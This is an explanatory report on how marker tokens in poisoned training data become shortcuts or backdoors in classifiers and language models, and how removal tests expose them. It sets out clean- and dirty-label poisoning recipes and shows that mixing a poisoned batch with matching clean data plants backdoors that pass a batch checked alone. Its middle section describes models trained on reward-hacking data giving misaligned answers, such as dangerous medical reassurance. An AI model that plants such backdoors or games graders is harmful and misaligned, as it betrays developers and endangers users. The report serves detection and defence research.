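# Marker tokens in poisoned training data: how a model learns them as a cue for the label, and how removing them at test time reveals it

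## What is a marker that gives away the label, and how does it get into training data?

A marker is a recognisable feature added to an input, such as a word, a formatting tag or a coloured patch in an image, that has no bearing on the right answer. If it appears mostly in training examples with one label, a model can learn to predict that label from the marker instead of the content. Sloppy data collection can cause this pattern, or an attacker can create it deliberately. The deliberate case is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data.

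Suppose a developer wants a program that tells favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The developer collects 1,000 reviews, 500 of each kind, and attaches the correct answer, called a label, to each. The reviews and their labels make up the training data. A program that sorts inputs into classes like this is a classifier, and the class it is meant to detect is the positive class. Here the positive class is the favourable reviews, and in a spam filter it is the spam. The developer also keeps some labelled reviews out of training and uses them as test data to measure how well the classifier works.

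Now suppose that all 500 favourable reviews contain the string "2014-09-25" and none of the unfavourable ones do. A model that only checked for the date would get every training review right. If the test reviews came from the same source and had the same quirk, the developer would see a perfect test score. Reviews from elsewhere would expose the problem, because the model would label a favourable review without the date negative and an unfavourable one with the date positive.

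A label cue is any feature that a model uses to predict the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Both the word "superb" and the date can be label cues. A shortcut is a label cue that works on the training data but fails when the data change slightly, as the date does but "superb" mostly does not.

### How much a marker gives away

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, ran a real version of this set-up, adding dates to one class of film reviews from the IMDB website, and they proposed a way to say precisely what is odd about such a date. Their definition rests on entropy, the standard measure of doubt about an outcome, in bits. For a token t (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text), the doubt that remains about the label y once t is known to be present is

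H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Take a word like "camera" that occurs equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews. Its entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5), or exactly 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss: seeing the word tells a reader nothing. For a word with 99% of its occurrences in favourable reviews, the sum is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. The date in the example comes out at zero.

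Under this definition, a token is spurious if its conditional entropy is far lower than that of any ordinary token in the vocabulary. The comparison matters more than the absolute figure because the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing an ordinary word depends on the dataset. An uninformative word would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty if 90% of the reviews were favourable, and 2.32 bits in a quiz with five equally common answers. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) extends the definition to images, where the feature may be a patch, a tint or a watermark.

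Such tokens are rare in clean datasets. Mateos Salles and Goyal's group computed the entropy of the tokens in the IMDB reviews and in a five-choice question set, and most had high entropy. They left out tokens that appear in fewer than 50 items. This is sensible because a word that occurs in five reviews has a one in sixteen chance of falling entirely into one class by luck, which makes its measured entropy zero.

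In a large vocabulary, some uninformative words will look informative by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives a lower bound on how many will do so, V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where V is the number of uninformative words, γ is how lopsided a word must look to count as informative, σ is the spread of the sampling noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50,000 such words and a threshold of three standard deviations, the bound is about 67. A word with low entropy is therefore worth checking, but the low entropy is only weak evidence that someone planted it.

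Entropy also can't distinguish a marker from a word that is relevant to the label. "Unwatchable" may leave very little doubt that a review is negative, and a model is right to use it. Someone has to decide which features are relevant. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task, however strong or weak the link. The same feature can be relevant to one task and spurious in another. For example, a date is irrelevant to judging a reviewer's opinion but is the best evidence available for guessing the year of the review. In the survey's terms, a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut arises only when a model relies on that correlation.

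The formula also leaves out how often the marker occurs. When the date appears in every favourable review and no unfavourable one, its absence gives away the label as surely as its presence. Suppose instead that it appeared in only a quarter of the favourable reviews, and still in no unfavourable ones. Its entropy would again be zero, but a review *without* the date would be favourable with a probability of 43%, leaving 0.99 bits of uncertainty. The model would then have to use the rest of the text to classify most reviews.

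### Accident, attack and design

A marker can get into training data by accident. Mateos Salles, Goyal and their co-authors list leftover markup, templates and metadata among the accidental sources. In the film example, the developer could take the favourable reviews from one website and the unfavourable ones from another, then use a clean-up script that fails to remove a date printed by the first site's page template. Real cases in the 2024 survey include medical models that relied on hospital identifiers when diagnosing pneumonia, and image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags.

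Some shortcuts don't involve a marker. The survey's running example is a classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds by the background of the photograph. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so the survey calls this correlation world-induced. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation exists only in the dataset because of how someone gathered it, and the survey calls it sampling-induced. Markers belong to this second group, which makes them easier to study, since one can usually delete a signature or a date without changing what the label describes.

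An attacker can create the same pattern on purpose. A poisoned item is a training example that someone has altered or added to change what the model learns. Some people plant markers for other reasons. Developers watermark models to show who owns them, and researchers build datasets with known flaws. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) describes a method for adding spurious words to a text collection so that language models trained on it without permission generalise badly.

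### False labels, true labels and backdoors

An attacker who wants a model to treat the date as a sign of a favourable review can poison the training data in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the date into unfavourable reviews and falsely relabels them "positive". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the date only into reviews that are already favourable and leaves their labels alone.

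The date has the same low entropy in both cases, but a careful reader of the data is more likely to notice false labels. A review that calls a film a waste of two hours but is labelled "positive" looks wrong even to someone who has never heard of poisoning, while a correctly labelled favourable review with a date in it looks normal. Clean-label poisoning is also easier for the attacker, who doesn't need to control the labels and can let the victim assign them. The IMDB experiment used clean-label poisoning, since the researchers added dates to one class and left its labels true.

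The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a learned rule that makes a model give a chosen output when a marker, called the trigger, is present and behave normally otherwise. The usual method in the survey is a dirty-label attack. The attacker adds a small number of training images with a coloured patch and labels them all "horse", and the trained model then classifies any image with that patch as a horse.

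The survey treats triggers as a special case of spurious correlation. The attacker adds an adversarial feature to the input features, which creates a correlation with the target label that undistorted data would not contain. This view is useful because methods for finding accidental shortcuts may also find backdoors, and vice versa. Mateos Salles draws the same parallel, writing in the thesis that its injection method is not a backdoor attack but that the mechanism is analogous.

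The words "behave normally otherwise" distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary shortcut. If all 500 favourable reviews contain the date, a model that relies on it will do badly on undated reviews, and its developer will find out as soon as some arrive. If only 25 contain it, the model still has to learn what praise looks like from the other 475. If it also learns to treat the date as decisive, it has a backdoor. It will handle undated reviews well, so good scores on ordinary test data won't reveal the rule, which tends to show only when the date is present.

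A model backdoor, as Microsoft uses the term, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is also distinct from malware, which an attacker can hide in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file. Malware scanners are the first defence against that.

### The spam filters

People argued about poisoned markers long before large language models, and the argument was about email. After the programmer Paul Graham published an essay on the idea in 2002, spam filters that learned from each user's own mail spread quickly. As Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, explain, such a filter works out from samples of spam and legitimate mail how probable it is that each word belongs to spam, and combines these figures into a score for the message. For a single word the calculation is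 Bayes' rule. If the word occurs in a share s of spam messages and a share h of legitimate ones, and a fraction q of all mail is spam, then a message that contains the word is spam with probability

qs / (qs + (1 − q)h).

Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words to lower their spam scores, but this changed what filters learned in the next round of training. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "weather" occurs in 2% of spam and 6% of legitimate messages. A message containing the word then has a 25% probability of being spam. If padding puts "weather" in 12% of spam messages, that probability rises to 67%, and the retrained filter treats the word as evidence of spam.

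Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested what would happen if spammers did this on purpose. They used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. To each spam message they added words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English, two in the subject line and 100 in the body. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. That works out at roughly 235 legitimate messages in the spam folder, up from about 87. With a filter that discarded uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

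By the entropy measure, these words are weak markers. Each appears in only about a tenth of the spam, and a word with a spam probability of 67% still leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the label. They did damage because the filter multiplies the evidence from all the words in a message, and ordinary email is full of common words. The padded messages were spam and were correctly labeled as spam in the filter's training data, so this was clean-label poisoning, years before most of the literature on neural networks.

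In the same experiment, the share of spam that the filter caught rose from 99.6% to 100%, so the padding did not help the spammers. The programmer Jonathan Zdziarski had written on a security mailing list that January that once a filter learns that the added words occur mostly in spam, they make spam easier to identify (Zdziarski, 2004, *spam with anti-bayesian parts*). Stern and colleagues compared the spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The attack would need all the big senders to cooperate, but any one of them could get more mail delivered than the rest by leaving out the padding. Filters with a long record of clean mail would also be slow to change, though a new filter that had seen only polluted mail would not have this protection.

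In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published attacks and added his own, which flooded a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute the probability of every spam word. The attack needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages through. He concluded that poisoning is real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

That verdict concerned filters that each user trained on a private mailbox. Developers now share datasets and finished models, so an attacker can reach many developers at once. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes one way to do this, which is to contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that fit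 a large language model to a particular task. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of these files, and users often deploy them after at most a quick check. In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anand (2026) says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can be enough to mislead a large language model.

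## Why does a model learn the marker when the content also gives the answer?

Even if every favourable review contains the date, a model could label every training review correctly from the other words alone. In practice it usually relies on the date as well, and sometimes on little else. We can see how this happens in a model with only two adjustable numbers.

### Two features and the smallest weights

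Suppose that a program reduces each review to two numbers. The content strength k measures how much praise the review contains, and the marker strength m measures how strongly the date registers. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_k k + w_m m.

Training adjusts the two weights until the score matches a target, which is 1 for a favourable review. If every favourable review has a content strength of 3 and a marker strength of 1, any weights with 3w_k + w_m = 1 fit the data perfectly. The model can therefore use content alone (weights of 1/3 and 0), the marker alone (0 and 1), or any of infinitely many mixtures of the two.

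Several choices of weights fit the data equally well, so the training method determines which one the model learns. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a linear model, each weight's shift is proportional to the strength of its feature, so if both weights start at zero, the content weight grows three times as fast as the marker weight. The score reaches 1 when the content weight is 0.3 and the marker weight is 0.1. Of all the weights that fit, these also have the smallest sum of squares, at 0.10, compared with 0.11 for content alone and 1 for the marker alone. Many training methods explicitly penalise large weights and end up with similar values.

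The marker therefore supplies a tenth of the score, even though the model could do without it. For content of strength k and a marker of strength m, the marker's share is m²/(k² + m²). Because the strengths are squared, the share changes quickly with them. With a content strength of 1 and a marker strength of 3, the marker supplies nine tenths of the score, and deleting it cuts the score from 1 to 0.1. With the original strengths, deleting it only cuts the score to 0.9. If the program calls a review favourable when its score is above 0.5, only deleting the stronger marker changes its answer.

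A real classifier also trains on unfavourable reviews. Suppose these have a content strength of −3, no marker and a target of −1, and the model also learns a constant that is added to every score. Each feature's share is then proportional to the square of its difference between the two classes. Content differs by 6 and the marker by 1, so the marker accounts for 1/37 of the gap in scores. With content strengths of 1 and −1 and a marker strength of 3, the marker accounts for 9/13.

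### How other training items shift the weights

The balance also depends on items that don't pair the two features. For example, we can add a second group of items to training data that contains the earlier marked items, with strengths 3 and 1 and a target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both groups are listed below.

| Items added | Content weight | Marker weight | Score of a marked item after deleting the marker |
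|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unmarked, same content, target 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unmarked, same content, target 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Marked, no content, target 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Each added group determines how the score is divided between the marker and the content. Unmarked items with the same content and a target of 0 require 3w_k = 0, so the content weight must be zero and the marker must supply the whole score. If those unmarked items have a target of 1 instead, they require 3w_k = 1, so the marker weight must be zero. Marked items without the content and with a target of 0 directly require the marker weight to be zero.

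Surprisingly, adding clean items to the training data can make the marker take over from the content. Suppose an attacker has added the date to some complaints about a film and falsely labelled them "positive". Adding undated complaints with the correct label "negative" then makes the model move all the weight from the complaint to the date.

### Homeopathic learning

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the same thing happens in neural networks. In its experiments, poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own produced a backdoor once they were mixed with clean examples of the same kind. Earlier studies had found that clean data could leave a backdoor unchanged, weaken it or confine it to inputs with the trigger, but the models in those studies didn't need clean data to learn the poisoned behaviour.

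The simplest experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. After training it normally, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and 500 poisoned images. The poisoned images were 0s to 4s with a white patch in the bottom right corner, all falsely labelled 7. The researchers then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched 0s to 4s with correct labels to the fine-tuning data, that figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of the same test images as 7.

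Without the clean digits, the network could fit the poisoned ones by learning that the shapes 0 to 4 should be labelled 7. The clean digits had the same shapes but different labels, so only the patch could account for the 7s. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the extra data had to be clean examples of the same digits that were poisoned.

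Most of the other experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. One group of experiments built on subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" through training data that have no visible connection to the trait. This works when both start out as the same model. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A student fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A new student fine-tuned on both sets answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. With Gemma, adding the extra lists raised the rate on prompts that mentioned Michael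 from 0% to 98.7%.

The extra training steps that come with a larger dataset do not seem to explain the higher German rate. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero at both extremes of the mix and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned data. An independent set of runs with the same mix gave 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Removing the names from all the examples reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings the researchers tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

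The effect doesn't depend on a teacher. In another experiment, the poisoned examples asked for a bird species and answered with one of 208 outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Earlier work had shown that training on such answers can make a model take on a 19th-century persona in unrelated conversations. After training on 600 of these examples, each beginning with the name Michael, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. Both rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. A researcher reread 220 of the answers it had counted as showing the persona and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The rest contained stray archaic phrases,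 but these still appeared only in answers to Michael.

The experiment most directly relevant to safety used reward hacking, or scoring well on a stated criterion without doing what the task is for. In one training example, the user asks for a definition and says they will grade it by its share of technical keywords, and the answer is just a string of keywords. The poisoned examples came with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that made passing the grading script the only goal. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as telling a worried relative that a child who may have swallowed a button battery will be fine.

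Under the grading-script prompt, a model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. Every training set had 970 examples, so the 20% set contained only 194 poisoned ones. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as for the untrained model. Each figure for the grading-script prompt comes from the point in training where the rate was highest, which inflates it a little. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method, so training only on poisoned examples barely raised the rate.

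The clean data have the strongest effect when they closely resemble the poisoned data. In the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples with other common datasets. The misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks and 6.0% with maths problems. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero. Replacing only half weakened the effect without removing it. A developer who checks a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding the batch to a larger collection of similar data.

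### The regression model behind the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small by means of a penalty λ on their squares. It has two features. One is the training task, such as continuing a list of numbers, with strength φ, and the other is the trigger, with strength s. After training on n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the model assigns to the trigger is, on average,

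L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where a = λ/φ² and c = λ/s². The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task.

This is the two-weight model from above with a penalty in place of an exact fit. When the penalty is close to zero and there are no clean examples, L approaches s²/(φ² + s²), the formula for the marker's share, so φ = 3 and s = 1 again give one tenth. With the same penalty and matching clean examples, L approaches 1, as in the second row of the table.

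Ridge regression also accounts for the number of examples. In the exact model, a single unmarked item with a target of 0 moves all the weight to the marker, but in ridge regression the weight shifts gradually. In the researchers' example, a = 50 and c = 1,500, which makes the task about five times as strong as the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. More clean data would raise L very little, because the number of poisoned examples limits it to 1/(1 + c/n_p), or 77%. Adding completely unrelated data instead leaves L at 3%.

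The ceiling fits the finding that poisoned examples have no effect below a certain number, however much clean data is used. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. The equation also produces the rise and fall at a fixed total, but it puts the peak at 50% poisoned data when the clean examples match perfectly. To give the observed peaks at 30% and 35%, q would have to be only 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for lists that differ mainly in the user's name.

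Measurements inside the German-speaking students also support the explanation. The researchers measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction that an explicit instruction to speak German produces. The instruction itself causes a shift of 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for prompts with Michael's name and 51 for prompts with other names, both too small to change the language of the answers. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift towards German was 600 units for prompts with Michael's name and almost none for prompts with other names.

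Some results don't fit the equation, in which L stays near zero without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it did so every time. A dataset of risky financial advice also made models misaligned without any clean data, and the researchers found no homeopathic effect with it.

The equation also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Gemma never learned to answer in German with plain gradient descent, but it did with AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser, at every adapter rank tested. The plain runs may have trained too little. Another possible reason is that an adaptive optimiser rescales the changes so that the weight of a weak feature grows almost as fast as that of a strong one. If both weights in the two-weight model grew at the same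 speed, each would end at 0.25, and the marker's share would be a quarter instead of a tenth.

Psychologists found a similar pattern in animal conditioning. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model, an animal that already associates one cue with food learns little about a second cue that always accompanies the first. Presenting the first cue without food weakens that association and lets the second cue gain strength. Clean examples have the same effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

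### Why markers are easy to learn

So far, this report has taken the strengths of the content and the marker as given, but in a neural network nobody sets them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that determine how much a network relies on a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. The date in the film reviews is high in both. It is easy to extract because it looks the same every time, while praise comes in thousands of forms and may depend on a "not" several words earlier.

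To study the two properties separately, they generated data with two hidden features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was right at most 90% of the time, but the researchers could amplify it. When the two were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong still had more influence than it would have in the best possible classifier, and the excess grew as the researchers added layers to the network. Networks also relied more on the larger shape in images that contained a circle and a square. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network better at recognising birds against the wrong kind of background.

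Their linear models showed almost no such bias, whereas in the derivation above a linear model's weights depend entirely on the strengths. The results differ because the two features varied separately in their experiment, so they disagreed on many items, and a linear model could learn from these how reliable each feature was. In the derivation the features always occur together, so the data contain no such evidence. Even a few disagreements may not be enough to prevent the bias. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a linear model depended more on an amplified shortcut than on a feature that predicted every label. It used the shortcut for the items where that worked and memorised the rest. The cause was again a preference for small weights. Standard training favours the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which is the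 one with the smallest weights that still give every item a high enough score.

How quickly a network learns each feature also matters. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early demonstration, in which a network trained on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats classified them by brightness alone. The paper calls the mechanism gradient starvation. With the usual loss function, a training item's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At the start p is about 0.5. Once the model has learned to use brightness and p has reached 0.99, each picture has a fiftieth of its original influence, so it does little to teach the network what a dog looks like. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network in which longer training, several standard remedies for overfitting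 and a change of optimiser all failed to recover the neglected feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures a feature's availability in realistic datasets by how quickly a given network would learn it.

Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. The linear model divides the score between features, but in the extreme form of this bias, networks use only the simplest one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports this in networks of many designs when several features all predict the label perfectly, and changing the other features has no effect on the networks' answers. In that case, the simple feature covers the whole dataset. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when simple features identify only some subgroups, networks still learn the complex features and use them for the remaining items.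 A date that appears in 25 of 500 favourable reviews is a simple feature that identifies only a subgroup.

Researchers have proposed many definitions of simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. Each rule's total is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus extra bits for every training item that it predicts imperfectly. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total. Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.3 bits per item, while the proper rule takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total until the training set reaches 900/0.2 = 4,500 items, after which the proper rule does.

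One test of the idea used coloured handwritten digits. Networks had to tell whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5, and colour was a simple but unreliable cue. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In some versions a watermark predicted the label better than shape did, but it came in many patterns that a network had to memorise. Networks then relied on shape at first and switched to the watermark when there was enough data to justify memorising the patterns. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

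If a marker appears in every item of one class and in none of the other, using it to predict the label wastes no bits on any item, so the proper rule never needs fewer bits overall. Collecting more data from the same source therefore won't make the model drop the marker. Earlier training may help, because a pretrained language model can already recognise praise and needs fewer extra bits to use it. Marty and colleagues suggest this as one benefit of pretraining, though their experiments used networks trained from scratch.

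Which feature a model learns also depends on the type of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small transformers, the design behind today's language models, with simpler multilayer perceptrons. The features were parity rules, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. A rule that spans more bits is harder to extract. Transformers did better than perceptrons when a feature sometimes gave the wrong label, and worse when it was hard to extract. In one test, five easy features were each right 60% of the time and a harder one was always right. With a fixed set of 8,000 items, both types usually failed to use the perfect feature once it spanned ten or more bits. With an endless supply of new items, the perceptrons improved but the transformers often did worse. If the pattern carries over to text, language models should learn a marker quickly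 even when it has exceptions. However, parity rules are very different from film reviews, and the two types of network also differed in size and training settings.

### Why true labels require more poisoned items

The two-weight model also explains why clean-label poisoning takes more effort than dirty-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, most of the favourable reviews don't contain the date. These unmarked reviews have the same content as the marked ones and a target of 1, so they move all the weight to the content. In a dirty-label attack, the training data contain many undated complaints labelled "negative", which move all the weight to the marker.

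*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) argues that a model will probably ignore the trigger if it can classify the poisoned images correctly from their normal features. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) make the same argument about text in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones.

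Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared dirty-label with clean-label poisoning. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, a language model that is very small by today's standards, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Both attacks used a short phrase, such as "Give your honest opinion.", to trigger the answer "positive". They measured the attack success rate as the share of negative test reviews that the model called positive when the phrase was present. They concluded that dirty-label poisoning needs at most 1/25 as many poisoned items as clean-label poisoning to do as well or better.

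That factor compares poisoning 5% of one class with poisoning 0.2% of the other, in a mixture of film and business reviews. Both attacks succeeded about 100% of the time, and the dirty-label one used 20 items. The factor was smaller, about 11, on SST2, a collection of short film reviews, where 181 clean-label items gave a success rate of 99% and 17 dirty-label items gave 100%. Neither comparison shows the smallest number of items each attack needed, so the factor is a rough guide.

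The clean-label attack succeeded much less often when fewer reviews were poisoned. With the single word "Seriously" as the trigger on SST2, Raghuram and colleagues measured a success rate on the training reviews of 91% when they poisoned 5% of the positive reviews, 50% at 3% and 10% at 1%. The 10% rate shows little effect from the attack, since small models misjudge some negative reviews anyway. At 3%, "Honestly" and "Xylophone" succeeded only 6% and 7% of the time. Dirty-label poisoning with "Seriously" reached 41% with only about seven items. The paper's explanation, which matches the table above, is that the other words in a truly positive review are enough for the model to learn the label, whereas in a negative review relabelled as positive, words like "boring" contradict the label, so the model has to rely on the trigger.

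Clean-label poisoning at 5% probably works because some reviews are less clear than others. If all were equally clear, by the same logic it should fail, since 95% of the positive reviews don't contain the trigger. Suppose every positive review has a target score of 1. If the unmarked reviews have a content strength of 3, the content weight is fixed at 1/3. If the marked reviews are lukewarm, with a content strength of 1, their content supplies only a third of the score, and the marker has to supply the other two thirds. The experiments in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* support this explanation. Slightly altering the poisoned images to make them harder to classify, while keeping their labels believable, was enough to make the attack work.

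## How do you test whether a model depends on a marker by removing it?

If a developer suspects that a model relies on the date in the film reviews, the simplest check is to delete the date, run the model again, and compare the outputs. This is a removal test. In an insertion test, the tester adds the marker to unmarked inputs and compares the outputs before and after. Both tests change only the input, so they work on a finished model even when the tester can't see its weights or training data, but the tester needs a candidate marker.

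1. Set aside reviews that the model did not train on, favourable and unfavourable, with and without the date. If no unfavourable review contains the date, step 4 will create some that do.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its answers, along with its probabilities if it gives any.
3. Delete the date from the marked reviews, change nothing else, and run the model again.
4. Add the date to the unmarked reviews, in the form and position it has in the training data, and run the model again.
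5. Compare each review with its own altered copy, keeping the two classes separate.

The pairing in step 5 matters because marked and unmarked reviews may differ in other ways. If the dated reviews come from a website with more enthusiastic users, a model that ignores the date will still call more of them favourable. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore treats a high rate of positive answers when a feature is present only as grounds for suspicion. It then tests the suspicion by removing the feature from each text and measuring how much the probability of the suspect label changes.

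A tester can count changed answers or measure changes in probability. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of language models that simulate how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, reports both. Its flip rate is the share of items whose predicted label changes when a shortcut feature is removed or altered. On one dataset, the rate was 11% for a fully fine-tuned Qwen model and zero for a version with only its output layer trained. Measuring probabilities can reveal a dependence too weak to change any answers. In the two-weight model above, deleting the weaker marker changed no answers but cut the score from 1 to 0.9, which would show up in an average. Averaging signed changes, as *UNMASK* does, is better than averaging absolute ones, because almost any edit moves the probability a little, so the average absolute change is rarely zero.

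### Needed or enough

Removing the marker tests whether it is necessary for the model's answer, while inserting it tests whether it is enough to produce that answer. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) defines a word as highly necessary for a prediction if, among similar texts that contain the word and get the same prediction, changing the word usually changes the prediction.

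Deleting a marker and adding it can give opposite results, so a tester who runs only one of these tests can miss a model's dependence on the marker. Suppose a model calls a review favourable if it contains either the date or praise. Deleting the date from favourable reviews changes nothing, since the praise is still there, but adding it to complaints makes the model label them all favourable. If the model instead requires both the date and praise, deleting the date makes it label every favourable review negative, while adding the date to complaints has no effect because they contain no praise.

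*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) sorts features by whether they are necessary or sufficient for the true label. A word like "not" may be necessary for a sentence's sentiment but not sufficient, so deleting it can change the correct label. A marker, such as the date, is neither necessary nor sufficient. The correct label therefore stays the same when the tester deletes or adds the marker, and the tester doesn't have to relabel the edited reviews.

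### A protocol with a known answer

To check whether a test for shortcuts works, researchers need models they know use a shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe a protocol for making such models. They wanted to evaluate salience methods, which score each word by its importance to a model's output, but the protocol is just as useful for checking a removal test.

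They sampled items from a real dataset and inserted one of two invented tokens, chosen at random, into each. They then gave each item the label assigned to its token, regardless of the text. Adding these synthetic items to the original data made it 20% larger, so about one training item in six carried a marker. In a balanced dataset, choosing the token at random gives about half of the synthetic items a false label, so the method mixes clean-label and dirty-label poisoning. Neither token occurred in the original data, so each always appeared with its assigned label.

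The researchers then trained two models of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data as a clean control. They also built a test set in which every item was synthetic, and used it for two checks:

- The model trained on the mixed data should score close to 100%, which would show that it had learned the rule and applied it to new items.
- The control model should score no better than chance, which would show that nothing else in the items gave away the label.

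In general, the second check is needed because a model could score highly by reading the text. That was not possible here because the labels were effectively random, so even a model that judged every review perfectly would match them only half the time.

Bastings and colleagues ran the protocol on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Besides the single token, they tried a token that counted only when a second one was present, and a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. For the two-token markers, they also added one of the tokens to some of the original items without changing the labels, so that its presence alone would not distinguish the synthetic items. The three datasets and three kinds of marker gave nine test sets. On average, BERT-type models scored 99.91% and LSTMs, an older design, scored 99.95%. The lowest score was 99.7%, and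 all the control models scored 50%.

On the original, unmarked test data, the models trained on the mixture were almost as accurate as the controls. The average loss was 0.6 percentage points on the short film reviews and at most 0.2 on the other two datasets. An ordinary accuracy check would therefore not have revealed the shortcut, but a removal test would, because no model could be expected to score above 50% on the synthetic test set once the tokens were deleted.

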